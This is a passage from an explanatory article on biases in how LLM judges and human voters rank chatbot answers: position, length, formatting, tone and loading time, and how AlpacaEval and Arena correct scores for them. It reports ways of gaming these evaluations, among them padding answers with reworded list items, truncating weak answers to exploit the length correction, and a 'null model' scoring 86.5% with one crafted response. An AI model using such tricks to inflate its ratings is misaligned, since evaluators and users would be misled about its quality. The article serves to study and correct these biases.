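If the model is right, a regression with a position term recovers the true 55%, because it estimates *b* alongside the strengths. But if X always comes first against Y, and there are no other comparisons, nobody can tell whether X wins on merit or position. Comparisons with a third answer, Z, can settle this even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose X always precedes Y and Z, and Y always precedes Z. The log-odds that X beats Y and the log-odds that Y beats Z add up to the difference in strength between X and Z plus 2*b*. The log-odds that X beats Z equal the same difference plus only one *b*, so subtracting them from the sum leaves *b*.

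| Method | Win rate of the better answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Better answer always first | 90% |
| Better answer always second | 14% |
| Random order | 52% |
| Both orders, ties count as half a win | 52% |
| Both orders, ties discarded | 60% |
| Position term in the regression | 55% |

Cai and colleagues tested the position term on real data, using five judges that are sensitive to order. When only 5% of the comparisons had their answers swapped, a regression that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human verdicts. Their method, which includes the term, stayed stable on all three datasets.

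The term does not recover the information lost to position bias, so the biased judge in the example still needs more than twice as many comparisons to match the precision of an unbiased one. The term also assumes that one number per judge describes the effect of position on every pair. A judge whose verdicts no longer depend on position may still disagree with people, so Cai and colleagues treat agreement with human preferences as a separate problem.

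### Left and right, top and bottom

People are harder to test by swapping the order of answers, because they may remember their first verdict. Researchers usually compare how often each position wins across many verdicts, but this reveals position bias only if the answers in both positions are equally good on average. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), human annotators favored the second response by 5.1 percentage points. The paper suggests that annotators may have been more impressed by what they read last, or that stronger models may have supplied the second response more often. *PRIMEAPE* found that annotators instead preferred the first response, A, in 58–64% of non-tied judgements on four of the five criteria. An uneven mix of models could also explain this result.

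Arena's published analysis of its 2025 voting data does not include a measure of how strongly voters favor the left or right answer. A modest preference would have little effect on scores if each model appears equally often on each side. Under that condition, even if voters chose the left of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a 100-point lead would shrink by about one point.

The effect can be far larger when one answer is easier to accept. Copilot Arena, an extension for the code editor VS Code, showed programmers two suggested completions, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepted the top one and Shift-Tab the bottom one, and each acceptance counted as a vote. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. Users chose the top completion 86% of the time, even though the order was random.

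Web search has a similar problem, since people click on the top results partly because they never look further down. A common click model assumes that a person clicks only after both examining a result and liking it:

P(click) = P(examining that position) × P(liking that item).

Suppose that 90% of people examine the top result and 30% examine the fifth. If 40% of those who examine the top result like it, and 60% of those who examine the fifth like that one, the top result gets clicks from 36% of people and the fifth from 18%, so the less appealing result gets twice as many clicks. Dividing each click rate by the examination rate recovers the 40% and the 60%. A search company can estimate examination rates by moving the same result between positions at random and measuring how its click rate changes, because the result's appeal should stay the same.

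A programmer who accepts the top completion without reading the other has not compared the two. Chi and colleagues argue that the choices weren't automatic, because users took a median of six seconds to accept the top completion and nine to accept the bottom one. Six seconds makes a reflex unlikely, but it is also enough time to read one short completion and ignore the other. When the two completions were similar, users who chose the bottom one took longer but users who chose the top one did not, which suggests that many who chose the top one never compared the two closely.

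Other readers may read both answers and still trust the top one more. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using GitHub's coding assistant, describes participants who assumed the assistant had ranked its suggestions with the closest match first.

The position effect in Copilot Arena also differed between models. In November 2024, Arena reported from an earlier set of votes that users accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86.7% of the time when it was on top and 23.4% when it was at the bottom. For Gemini Flash, the rates were 85% and 12.8%. The gap between the two models was therefore 1.7 percentage points on top and 10.6 at the bottom. The gap would be the same in both positions if a fixed share of users read the bottom completion and chose fairly while everyone else accepted the top one. A single position term doesn't fit these figures either, and Arena had no explanation at the time.

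Copilot Arena randomized the order of answers to deal with position, but its regression had no position term. By the formula above, an 86% preference for one slot cuts the measured gaps between closely matched models roughly in half. This may be one reason the strengths on its leaderboard were so close together, from 0.07 for a DeepSeek model to −0.15 for GPT-4o mini.

### The order of votes within a session

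The timing of a vote can also matter. Since May 2025, visitors to Arena have been able to continue a conversation after voting. The site then picks two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. After a tie, or a vote that both answers are bad, each new model instead gets the previous answer from its own side. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published in July 2025, examined how scores depend on a vote's place in this sequence. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes.

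Counting later votes as well as first votes lowered the score of every Gemini model. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 also fell noticeably, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick rose. To see whether inherited context was responsible, LMArena looked separately at battles where the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model. In these battles, Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline between the first and second vote was much smaller, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was smaller still. LMArena infers that Gemini models do better when they continue from other Gemini models' answers. The same check on OpenAI's models gave mixed results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often in later votes than in first votes, which LMArena interprets as a sign of strength in longer conversations.

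The Gemini comparison is suggestive, but it selects battles whose voters had just chosen a Gemini answer. Those voters may like Gemini's style or be asking for something Gemini does well, and either would help the next Gemini model regardless of the context it inherited. Arena could separate these explanations by passing on the losing answer instead of the winning one in a random subset of battles.

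This effect is also less clearly a bias. Both models in a battle answer at the same point in the session and usually continue from the same text, and continuing a long conversation well is a real ability. But most people don't change models after every answer, so a model that does poorly at continuing another model's conversation may still do well in ordinary use. Arena's ranking counted the later votes as well as the first ones. The same question applies to the battles that now interrupt one-model chats, because the competing models may be continuing a conversation that they didn't write.

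## Length: why longer answers win and how scores are corrected

Unlike its position, an answer's length often affects its quality. A longer answer may include a step or a warning that the shorter one leaves out, and a judge is right to prefer it for that reason. But it may also repeat itself and only look more thorough. Researchers use experiments to distinguish the two cases.

The combined effect can be large. When Zarei and colleagues first compared news summaries without a length limit, the longer one won 74% of the pairs, although the average winner was only 13 to 14 words longer than the loser. They then asked for a set length, but only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of it, so a program counted the words and sent each draft back until it complied. With this limit, the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. But a limit leaves less room for both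 facts and padding, so the drop doesn't show which of them had made longer summaries win.

### Padding that adds nothing

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of padding alone in 2023 with a "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. A five-item list became ten items that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version for 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 did for two.

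Some later judges resist padding less well than GPT-4 did. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so the right verdict was a tie. Llama and the two Gemini models chose the longer answer clearly more often than the shorter one. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer on six more pairs than the longer one, a margin that chance could explain.

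Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, got a more reassuring result with 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026 and all five of Soumik's judges. Across 2,391 comparisons of ordinary MT-Bench answers, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
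|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two columns measure different things. Ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, so if some of the long ones are poor, a judge's preference for padding may not show up in the correlation. The correlation also depends on the material being judged. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b had correlations of about 0.01 or less in this test, but both were also among Zarei and colleagues' judges, whose correlations on the unrestricted summaries averaged about 0.25. A low correlation on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that a judge will be free of length bias on another.

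Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. That is the right choice, but a cut-off answer is easy to spot. A finished answer that omits one important fact would be a harder test.

Some reward models now prefer shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school maths problems, using solutions that a language model had rewritten to be two to three times longer. An older reward model picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the verbose one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. Skywork-Qwen-8B, a newer model, picked it 71.0% of the time when it was verbose and 84.9% when it was concise. A preference for brevity is also a bias if it makes a judge reject a correct solution because its explanation is long.

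### Padding and human readers

People reward padding too. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) lengthened ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating headings, copying the summary into other sections and pasting in the paper's own abstract. They then randomly assigned each of 458 experienced reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 out of 7 and the originals 3.73.

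A randomly chosen reader of the padded version gave a higher score than a randomly chosen reader of the original 64% of the time, counting ties as half. On Arena, a 64% win rate would correspond to a 100-point lead. The effect was largest (71%) when readers scored whether the review covered everything it should, and smallest (57%) when they scored whether it showed an understanding of the paper, so they seem to have mistaken length for thoroughness. However, Arena's voters see both answers side by side and might notice the repetition more easily.

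Extra explanation doesn't necessarily help readers judge accuracy either. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants shown long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) gave a right answer more credence than a wrong one 54% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 57% with a bare statement of how sure the model was, which is not a meaningful difference. Readers may also value text they don't read closely. In a small study of health chatbots, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants tended to say they valued longer answers, but they were more likely to scan them.

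In the multilingual comparisons of *PARIKSHA* (2024), people favoured longer answers slightly more than LLM judges did, but the preference weakened when the answers differed by more than 100 words. The paper suggests that the longest answers may have contained gibberish, because the models were weak in some of the languages.

### When the extra words matter

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide an answer's quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which is how much information it contains. When they repeated GPT-4's answer three times, adding length but no information, it lost to the single copy more often than it won. Asking GPT-4 for more detail raised its win rate, and asking it to be concise lowered it. They conclude that length affects verdicts mainly because longer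 answers usually contain more information. However, the judge in these tests was a version of GPT-4, and the padding that fooled Soumik's judges was subtler than a triple copy.

Shorter answers can leave out useful information. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested the effect of giving a chatbot a stored note that its user likes short answers. With the note, the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 478 words to 84. The share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%, and the share of optional items fell from 45% to 23%. The model cut the less important material more heavily, but a judge would often have had good reason to prefer its longer answers.

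The effect of extra length on ratings probably depends on how much the answer already covers. Two medical studies from 2026 found opposite patterns in experts' ratings. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, which concerns hip replacement, doubling an answer's length was associated with 16 times the odds of a higher accuracy rating. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, longer answers got slightly lower ratings for completeness and quality, with correlations of −0.22 and −0.24. Two of the models in the hip study averaged only 62 and 78 words per answer, whereas the averages in the spinal study ran from 294 to 462. A 70-word answer can easily omit criteria that a longer one would include, while a 450-word answer may already contain everything useful. Neither study varied length experimentally,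 so this is only a plausible reading.

Even real information can mislead a judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that judges of answers about images tend to favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. In the original data, favouring the more informative answer would lead to the wrong choice on 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) similarly found that the preferred answers in clinical comparisons were longer but no better on safety.

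### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known correction for length. For each instruction in AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares the evaluated model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The ordinary win rate is the average of these probabilities. The corrected win rate is an estimate of what that average would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

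The method starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each instruction:

P(model wins) = logistic(*m* + *c* · tanh(*d*/*s*) + *k* · *g*)

where "logistic" is the curve from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns any number into a probability.

The model term, *m*, is the model's general advantage over the baseline. It is negative if the model is weaker than the baseline.

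In the length term, *d* is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of this difference across the instructions. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1 for longer answers and at −1 for shorter ones. An answer that is longer by one standard deviation gives 0.76 and one that is longer by two gives 0.96, so the second standard deviation adds much less than the first. The coefficient *c* measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on this model follow length.

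The instruction term accounts for the baseline being harder to beat on some tasks than on others. The baseline might, for example, be unusually good at coding. Dubois and colleagues first use all the models together to estimate a difficulty value, *g*, for every instruction. They then hold these values fixed and fit *m*, *c* and *k* for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. Accounting for differences in difficulty makes the other estimates more precise but doesn't correct a bias.

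To get the corrected win rate, they set the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predictions over all the instructions. Suppose that *m* is −0.3 and *c* is 0.8, and that there are only two instructions:

| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length, in standard deviations | 1 | 2 |
| Model term | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Length term | +0.61 | +0.77 |
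| Instruction term | +0.20 | −0.50 |
| Predicted chance of winning | 62% | 49% |
| The same without the length term | 48% | 31% |

The average falls from 56% to 39%. The model appeared to beat the baseline, but the regression attributes its lead to length.

### What the correction changed

Dubois and colleagues tested the method in early 2024 by telling models to answer either as concisely as possible, while keeping all necessary information, or in as much detail as possible. The table shows how much each model's win rate, in per cent, changed between the concise instruction and the detailed one.

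| Model | Raw, brief to verbose | Corrected, brief to verbose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points, and the length correction reduced that difference to about 10 points. Mixtral's range of win rates almost disappeared. The other three models' ranges hardly changed in percentage points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. Dubois and colleagues measure the spread relative to each model's average win rate. By that measure, it fell from 25% to 10%, partly because the corrected win rates are higher. Some difference should remain after the correction, because a model that tries to be brief may leave out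 something useful.

The correction also rearranged the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A fine-tuned Mistral model whose answers were more than twice as long fell eight places, from 34.9% to 30.0%.

The rank correlation with Arena also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for a real improvement was modest (*p* = 0.07). LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Arena, measured a lower correlation of 0.908 on 20 top models in April 2024, about the same as MT-Bench's 0.913. Agreement with Arena is also an imperfect test of a length correction, because Arena's voters may favour longer answers too.

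Researchers still use the benchmark, mostly to compare training methods for small models. *LSC-DPO* (2026) uses the corrected win rate as its main AlpacaEval measure because preference training can make answers longer. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues also report it in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), for experiments they ran in 2024. They replaced the usual judge and baseline, so the correlation of 0.98 may not apply to their scores. They also cite a demonstration of a kind of manipulation that controlling for length doesn't prevent, in which a "null model" reached a corrected win rate of 86.5% by giving the same specially crafted response to every instruction.

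AlpacaEval is out of date as a ranking of current models, but its method of correcting for length is still in use. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official leaderboard file dates from 27 December 2024 and includes no leading models from 2026. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses a length term built into the Bradley-Terry regression of a later benchmark, Arena-Hard v2, and Arena's own regression also has a length coefficient.

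### When length carries information

The correction treats the whole effect of length as unwanted. If a model wins because its longer answers contain more useful facts, the regression can attribute part of that advantage to length and remove it. Hu and colleagues checked this by having people compare AlpacaEval's standard reference answers with GPT-4's answers under three different prompts, including an "enhanced" prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

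| Prompt | People's win rate | Judge's raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate was closer to people's choices in every row. People chose the enhanced answers two thirds of the time, but after correction those answers scored no better than the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the corrected rate doesn't predict what people will choose, but it doesn't prove that the rate misjudges quality, because these people may also have mistaken length for thoroughness, as Goldberg and colleagues' reviewers did.

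Hu and colleagues instead propose matching answer lengths before judging. Their version of AlpacaEval, AdapAlpaca, has reference answers in five length bands, each 200 words wide, and compares every answer with a reference from the same band. With this matching, the judge's win rates differed from human win rates by about one point on average. They also used AdapAlpaca to re-examine direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that tends to lengthen answers. DPO raised the win rates of three Tülu 2 models by 4.7 to 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 3.2 to 7.0 points with matched references, so most of the gain remained. The matching is loose, since a 30-word answer can still be compared with a 190-word reference. The method also relies on GPT-4 to write equally good references at every length, which may mean padding some and cutting others.

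### When a model's length hardly varies

The regression can only estimate the effect of length if the length difference varies. Suppose a model's answers are always 300 to 500 characters longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 50. The difference is then at least six standard deviations on every instruction, so tanh is always practically 1. The length term becomes a constant, *c*, added to another constant, *m*. If the model wins 62% of the time, *m* could be 0.5 and *c* zero, or *m* could be zero and *c* 0.5. The corrected win rate would be 62% in the first case and 50% in the second, but both fit the data about equally well.

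In practice, a penalty on large values of *c* determines how the regression divides credit between the model and length. Dubois and colleagues added it to stop developers from gaming the score by cutting a model's weak answers to a few characters and leaving its best ones intact. The regression then attributes the losses to the short answers' length. Without the penalty, this trick turned GPT-4's raw score of 3.7% into a corrected score of 25.9%. The penalty reduced the corrected score to 12.2%, which is still above the raw score. Because the penalty makes the regression attribute wins to the model term first, a model that is always longer than the baseline tends to keep some of the advantage that the correction is supposed to remove.

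Length correction changes little when a model's answers are always about as long as the baseline's. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) found that raw and corrected win rates agreed within one or two points, as expected when the source text largely fixes the length of a translation. It also estimates that the correction needs about 400 items per comparison, so small test sets can't support it even when lengths vary.

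## Formatting and tone: adjusting Arena scores for style

Longer answers on Arena also tend to have more headings, bullet points and bold type, so correcting for length alone may miss part of what attracts voters. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024, introduced style control, which adjusts for length and formatting together. LMSYS developed it because GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high on the leaderboard, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested.

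### The style terms in the regression

LMSYS counts four traits of each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items. The last three come from Markdown, a notation that chat sites display as formatted text. For each trait, the difference between answers A and B is

(A − B) / (A + B).

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens gives a difference of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The measure can't exceed 1, and an answer with one bold phrase already reaches that maximum against an answer with none, so thirty bold phrases would count the same as one.

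LMSYS then standardises each difference, so that one unit is one standard deviation across all battles. If the standard deviation for length were 0.3, for example, one unit would separate an answer of 650 tokens from one of 350. The standardised differences, *z*, enter the Bradley-Terry regression as extra terms:

P(A beats B) = logistic(*a* − *b* + *g*₁*z*₁ + *g*₂*z*₂ + *g*₃*z*₃ + *g*₄*z*₄).

A program finds the models' strengths (*a*, *b* and so on) and the four style coefficients (*g*₁ to *g*₄) together by minimising the same total penalty as before. The strengths now predict the result between two answers that match on all four traits. Each style coefficient is the change in an answer's log-odds of winning when it has one standard deviation more of that trait than the other answer.

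Suppose A is stronger than B by 0.10, its answer is one standard deviation longer, and the length coefficient is 0.249. Adding the strength difference and the length effect gives 0.349, so A should win 59% of such battles, compared with 52% if the answers were equally long. If A's answers were usually that much longer, A would lead by about 61 points under the ordinary regression and about 17 with style control.

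Unlike length-controlled AlpacaEval, Arena uses one length coefficient for all models, so it can use battles between other models to estimate the effect of length for a model whose response length hardly varies. This assumes that extra length has the same effect for every model, whether it consists of useful detail or padding.

### What the adjustment changed in 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression three times, with all four traits, with formatting alone and with length alone.

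| Trait | All four traits | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of battles between equally strong models. This advantage equals 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place on the text leaderboard of November 2026. The same increase in list items adds about five points, and in headers or bold phrases it adds three or four.

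Leaving length out of the regression raises the list coefficient from 0.031 to 0.111, and the apparent value of lists from five points to 19. Answers with more list items are usually longer, so without a length term the list coefficient includes part of the effect of length. Adding length reduces the sum of the three formatting coefficients by about two thirds, from 0.211 to 0.074, while adding formatting barely changes the length coefficient. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor. Even with length included, the list coefficient may not measure the effect of lists alone, since lists may also accompany traits that nobody counted.

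The adjustment moved some models a long way, as these examples from the overall ranking show.

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | All four traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
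| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five of these models tied for 6th place before the adjustment and ranked between 4th and 18th after it. Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the length adjustment and eight from the formatting adjustment, although length has the larger coefficient. A model's shift depends on its style as well as on the coefficients, so Opus probably used little formatting relative to the length of its answers. On Arena's "hard prompts", Opus rose from 14th to 7th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to a tie for 1st, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th.

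### Tone and emoji

In 2025, Arena extended the method to tone and emoji in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that recent models sounded more emotional than older ones. It counted emoji and had Gemini 2.0 Flash give the chatbot's side of each conversation one of five tone labels. "Very positive" means extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "neutral" means calm and factual, and "very negative" covers anger, sarcasm and strong dismissal. Arena told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject was pleasant.

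| Tone of one answer | Tone of the other | Win rate of the first |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Negative | 78% |
| Very positive | Neutral | 64% |
| Very negative | Negative | 65% |
| Very negative | Neutral | 54% |

Neutral answers lost to every other tone except "negative", which covers mild criticism and frustration. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones. Arena suggests that many of these were replies to users who had asked for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me". A chatbot that insults such a user is following instructions, unlike one that politely declines. The tone labels don't show whether the user wanted an insult, because the classifier doesn't use the user's prompt.

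These win rates also mix the effect of tone with the quality of the models. If newer models are both more cheerful and more capable, cheerful answers will win more often even if voters don't care about tone. The regression partly corrects for this by estimating a separate strength for each model. Arena reports that a positive tone still had a strong positive effect in the regression, even without the formatting terms. Claude 3.7 rose in the adjusted ranking, while Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped. Meta had customised that version for human preference, according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025).

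### Loading time on SEAL Showdown

Voters also see how quickly an answer arrives. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that accounts for this. The leaderboard's comparisons interrupt ordinary conversations. The user's current model and a randomly chosen opponent both reply to the latest message, with their names hidden, and the two answers appear as the models write them. The regression includes terms for the differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time, and for being the model already in the conversation.

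Before adjustment, length had a large effect. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also preferred more formatting and, less predictably, slower answers. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought. Its model rankings depend heavily on which traits it adjusts for.

| Model | No adjustment | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
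|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Adjusting for loading time alone drops the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before it answers, from second to seventh. When the regression also adjusts for length and Markdown, the model drops only to third. Longer answers take longer to load, so the loading-time coefficient probably includes some of the effect of length when the regression omits length, as the list coefficient did on Arena.

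Slow answers may also be better. In direct comparisons, the thinking versions of Claude models did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, with little difference on easy ones. Correcting scores for waiting time could remove some of that advantage. Scale AI acknowledges that unmeasured traits could explain the preference for slow answers. An experiment could settle the question by delaying the same answer for some users but not others.

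The Markdown adjustment improved o3's rank because OpenAI's API often returned the model's answers without Markdown, and Scale AI showed them as they came instead of asking for formatting. Asking for formatting might have changed o3's unadjusted rank without any change in the model, which is a good reason to adjust.

### What Arena adjusts for in 2026

Arena applies style control to its main text ranking by default. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dates this default to May 2025, and Arena's own records fit that date. In August 2025, Arena announced that its Search leaderboard would return to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. Arena would not have needed this exception if unadjusted rankings were the default. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without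 style control, and its image, video and web-development rankings in a single version.

Arena still appears to control for the same four traits as in 2024. Huang and colleagues used those four in October 2026 when they followed Arena's implementation for their own smaller arena. Arena had promised in 2025 to add sentiment control to every category soon, but its changelog for July 2025 to October 2026 lists no such change, and it publishes no sentiment-controlled rankings. A cheerful tone and emoji therefore still seem to raise a model's score, except where their effect overlaps with that of length or formatting, which Arena controls for.

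Arena added two other terms to the regression on 12 May 2026, along with the votes from battles that interrupt one-model chats. It found that voters in these battles favoured the model on the left, and that a model had an advantage when the earlier part of the conversation was with a model from the same company. The second finding supports LMArena's earlier inference about Gemini models. The new terms apply to the text, vision, search and document rankings.

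### Unlisted traits and unstable coefficients

Style control can adjust only for listed traits, and a French study shows how much a short list may leave out. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models, excluding ties, from Compar:IA, a voting site that the French government runs on the same principle as Arena. They added emoji, code blocks, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary to Arena's four traits. They measured variety as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 tokens.

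Variety had the largest positive coefficient. An increase of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 16.8%, or about 27 points, compared with 18 points for bold type and 14 for length. Variety was almost unrelated to length (a correlation of 0.05), so Arena's length term would not remove its effect. The effect is not necessarily a bias, because technical terms and names also increase variety. It persisted when the researchers left out capitalised words, but it may still partly reflect more specific content.

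The coefficients for formatting shrank as more traits were added to the regression. The table shows the increase in the odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait. The last column is based on slightly fewer battles.

| Trait | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
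| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

Lists appear to help a response win when considered alone, but they have almost no association with winning in the full regression. Bold type remains clearly associated with winning, although the association shrinks by more than half. It is unclear which column is right, because adding another trait to the regression might change the figures again.

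Style coefficients also differ between sets of votes. In RSI Arena, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared the chatbots in anonymous battles. The agents then used the votes to train their chatbots further, and people compared the new versions. Huang and colleagues estimated the coefficients separately for each round.

| Trait | Arena, 2024 | Round 1 (95% interval) | Round 2 (95% interval) |
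|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The first round had only 795 votes and the second 1,096, so chance could explain much of the change between them. Chance is less likely to explain the high coefficient for lists, which was well above Arena's 0.031 in both rounds. An operator that used Arena's 2024 values instead of estimating its own would have left most of the apparent effect of lists in the scores.

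Even within one arena, a single coefficient can hide opposite preferences. On Compar:IA, code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests, which nearly cancel out in the overall figure. The researchers sorted the requests by keyword and had not validated the categories. Bold type raised the odds by 15.8% when the vote followed a single user message, but by 3.1% in longer conversations. Voters may rely less on visible structure once they have other evidence about the models. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may also differ in other ways.

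The effect of length also varied. An extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among answers of below-average length and by 6.3% among longer answers. Zilinskas and colleagues measured the absolute difference in tokens, and an extra 200 tokens matter more to a short answer than to a long one. Arena measures the difference relative to the answers' length, which should remove some of this contrast, though perhaps not all.

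### Quality that comes with style

The most serious problem with style control is that, like AlpacaEval's length correction, it may subtract real quality. LMSYS gave the example of a model that writes out its reasoning step by step, which makes its answer longer and more likely to be right. Arena applies the same length coefficient to all models, so every model with long answers loses some credit, even when the extra length made its answers right.

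In Compar:IA's data, models that used more bold type, lists and headers had higher unadjusted ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Voters may have overrated those models because of their formatting, or better models may organise their answers better. It isn't possible to tell which from the votes alone, because the ratings are calculated from those same votes.

If style control mainly removed a bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that don't depend on preference, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with such tests. For the 38 models that also appear on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the unadjusted ranking, 0.703 after the formatting adjustment and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks they used, although each difference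 was small enough to be due to chance. This is weak evidence against the adjustment, since most of these benchmarks test science, mathematics or code, while people on Compar:IA also want advice or help with writing. But the results don't support the idea that the adjusted ranking reflects ability better.

On Compar:IA's live site in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Anyone who already believed GPT-5.3 was the better model will find the adjusted ranking more plausible. As Zilinskas and colleagues point out, that belief comes from other evaluations, so it isn't an independent check. Neither model was among the 38 in the comparison with Epoch's index.

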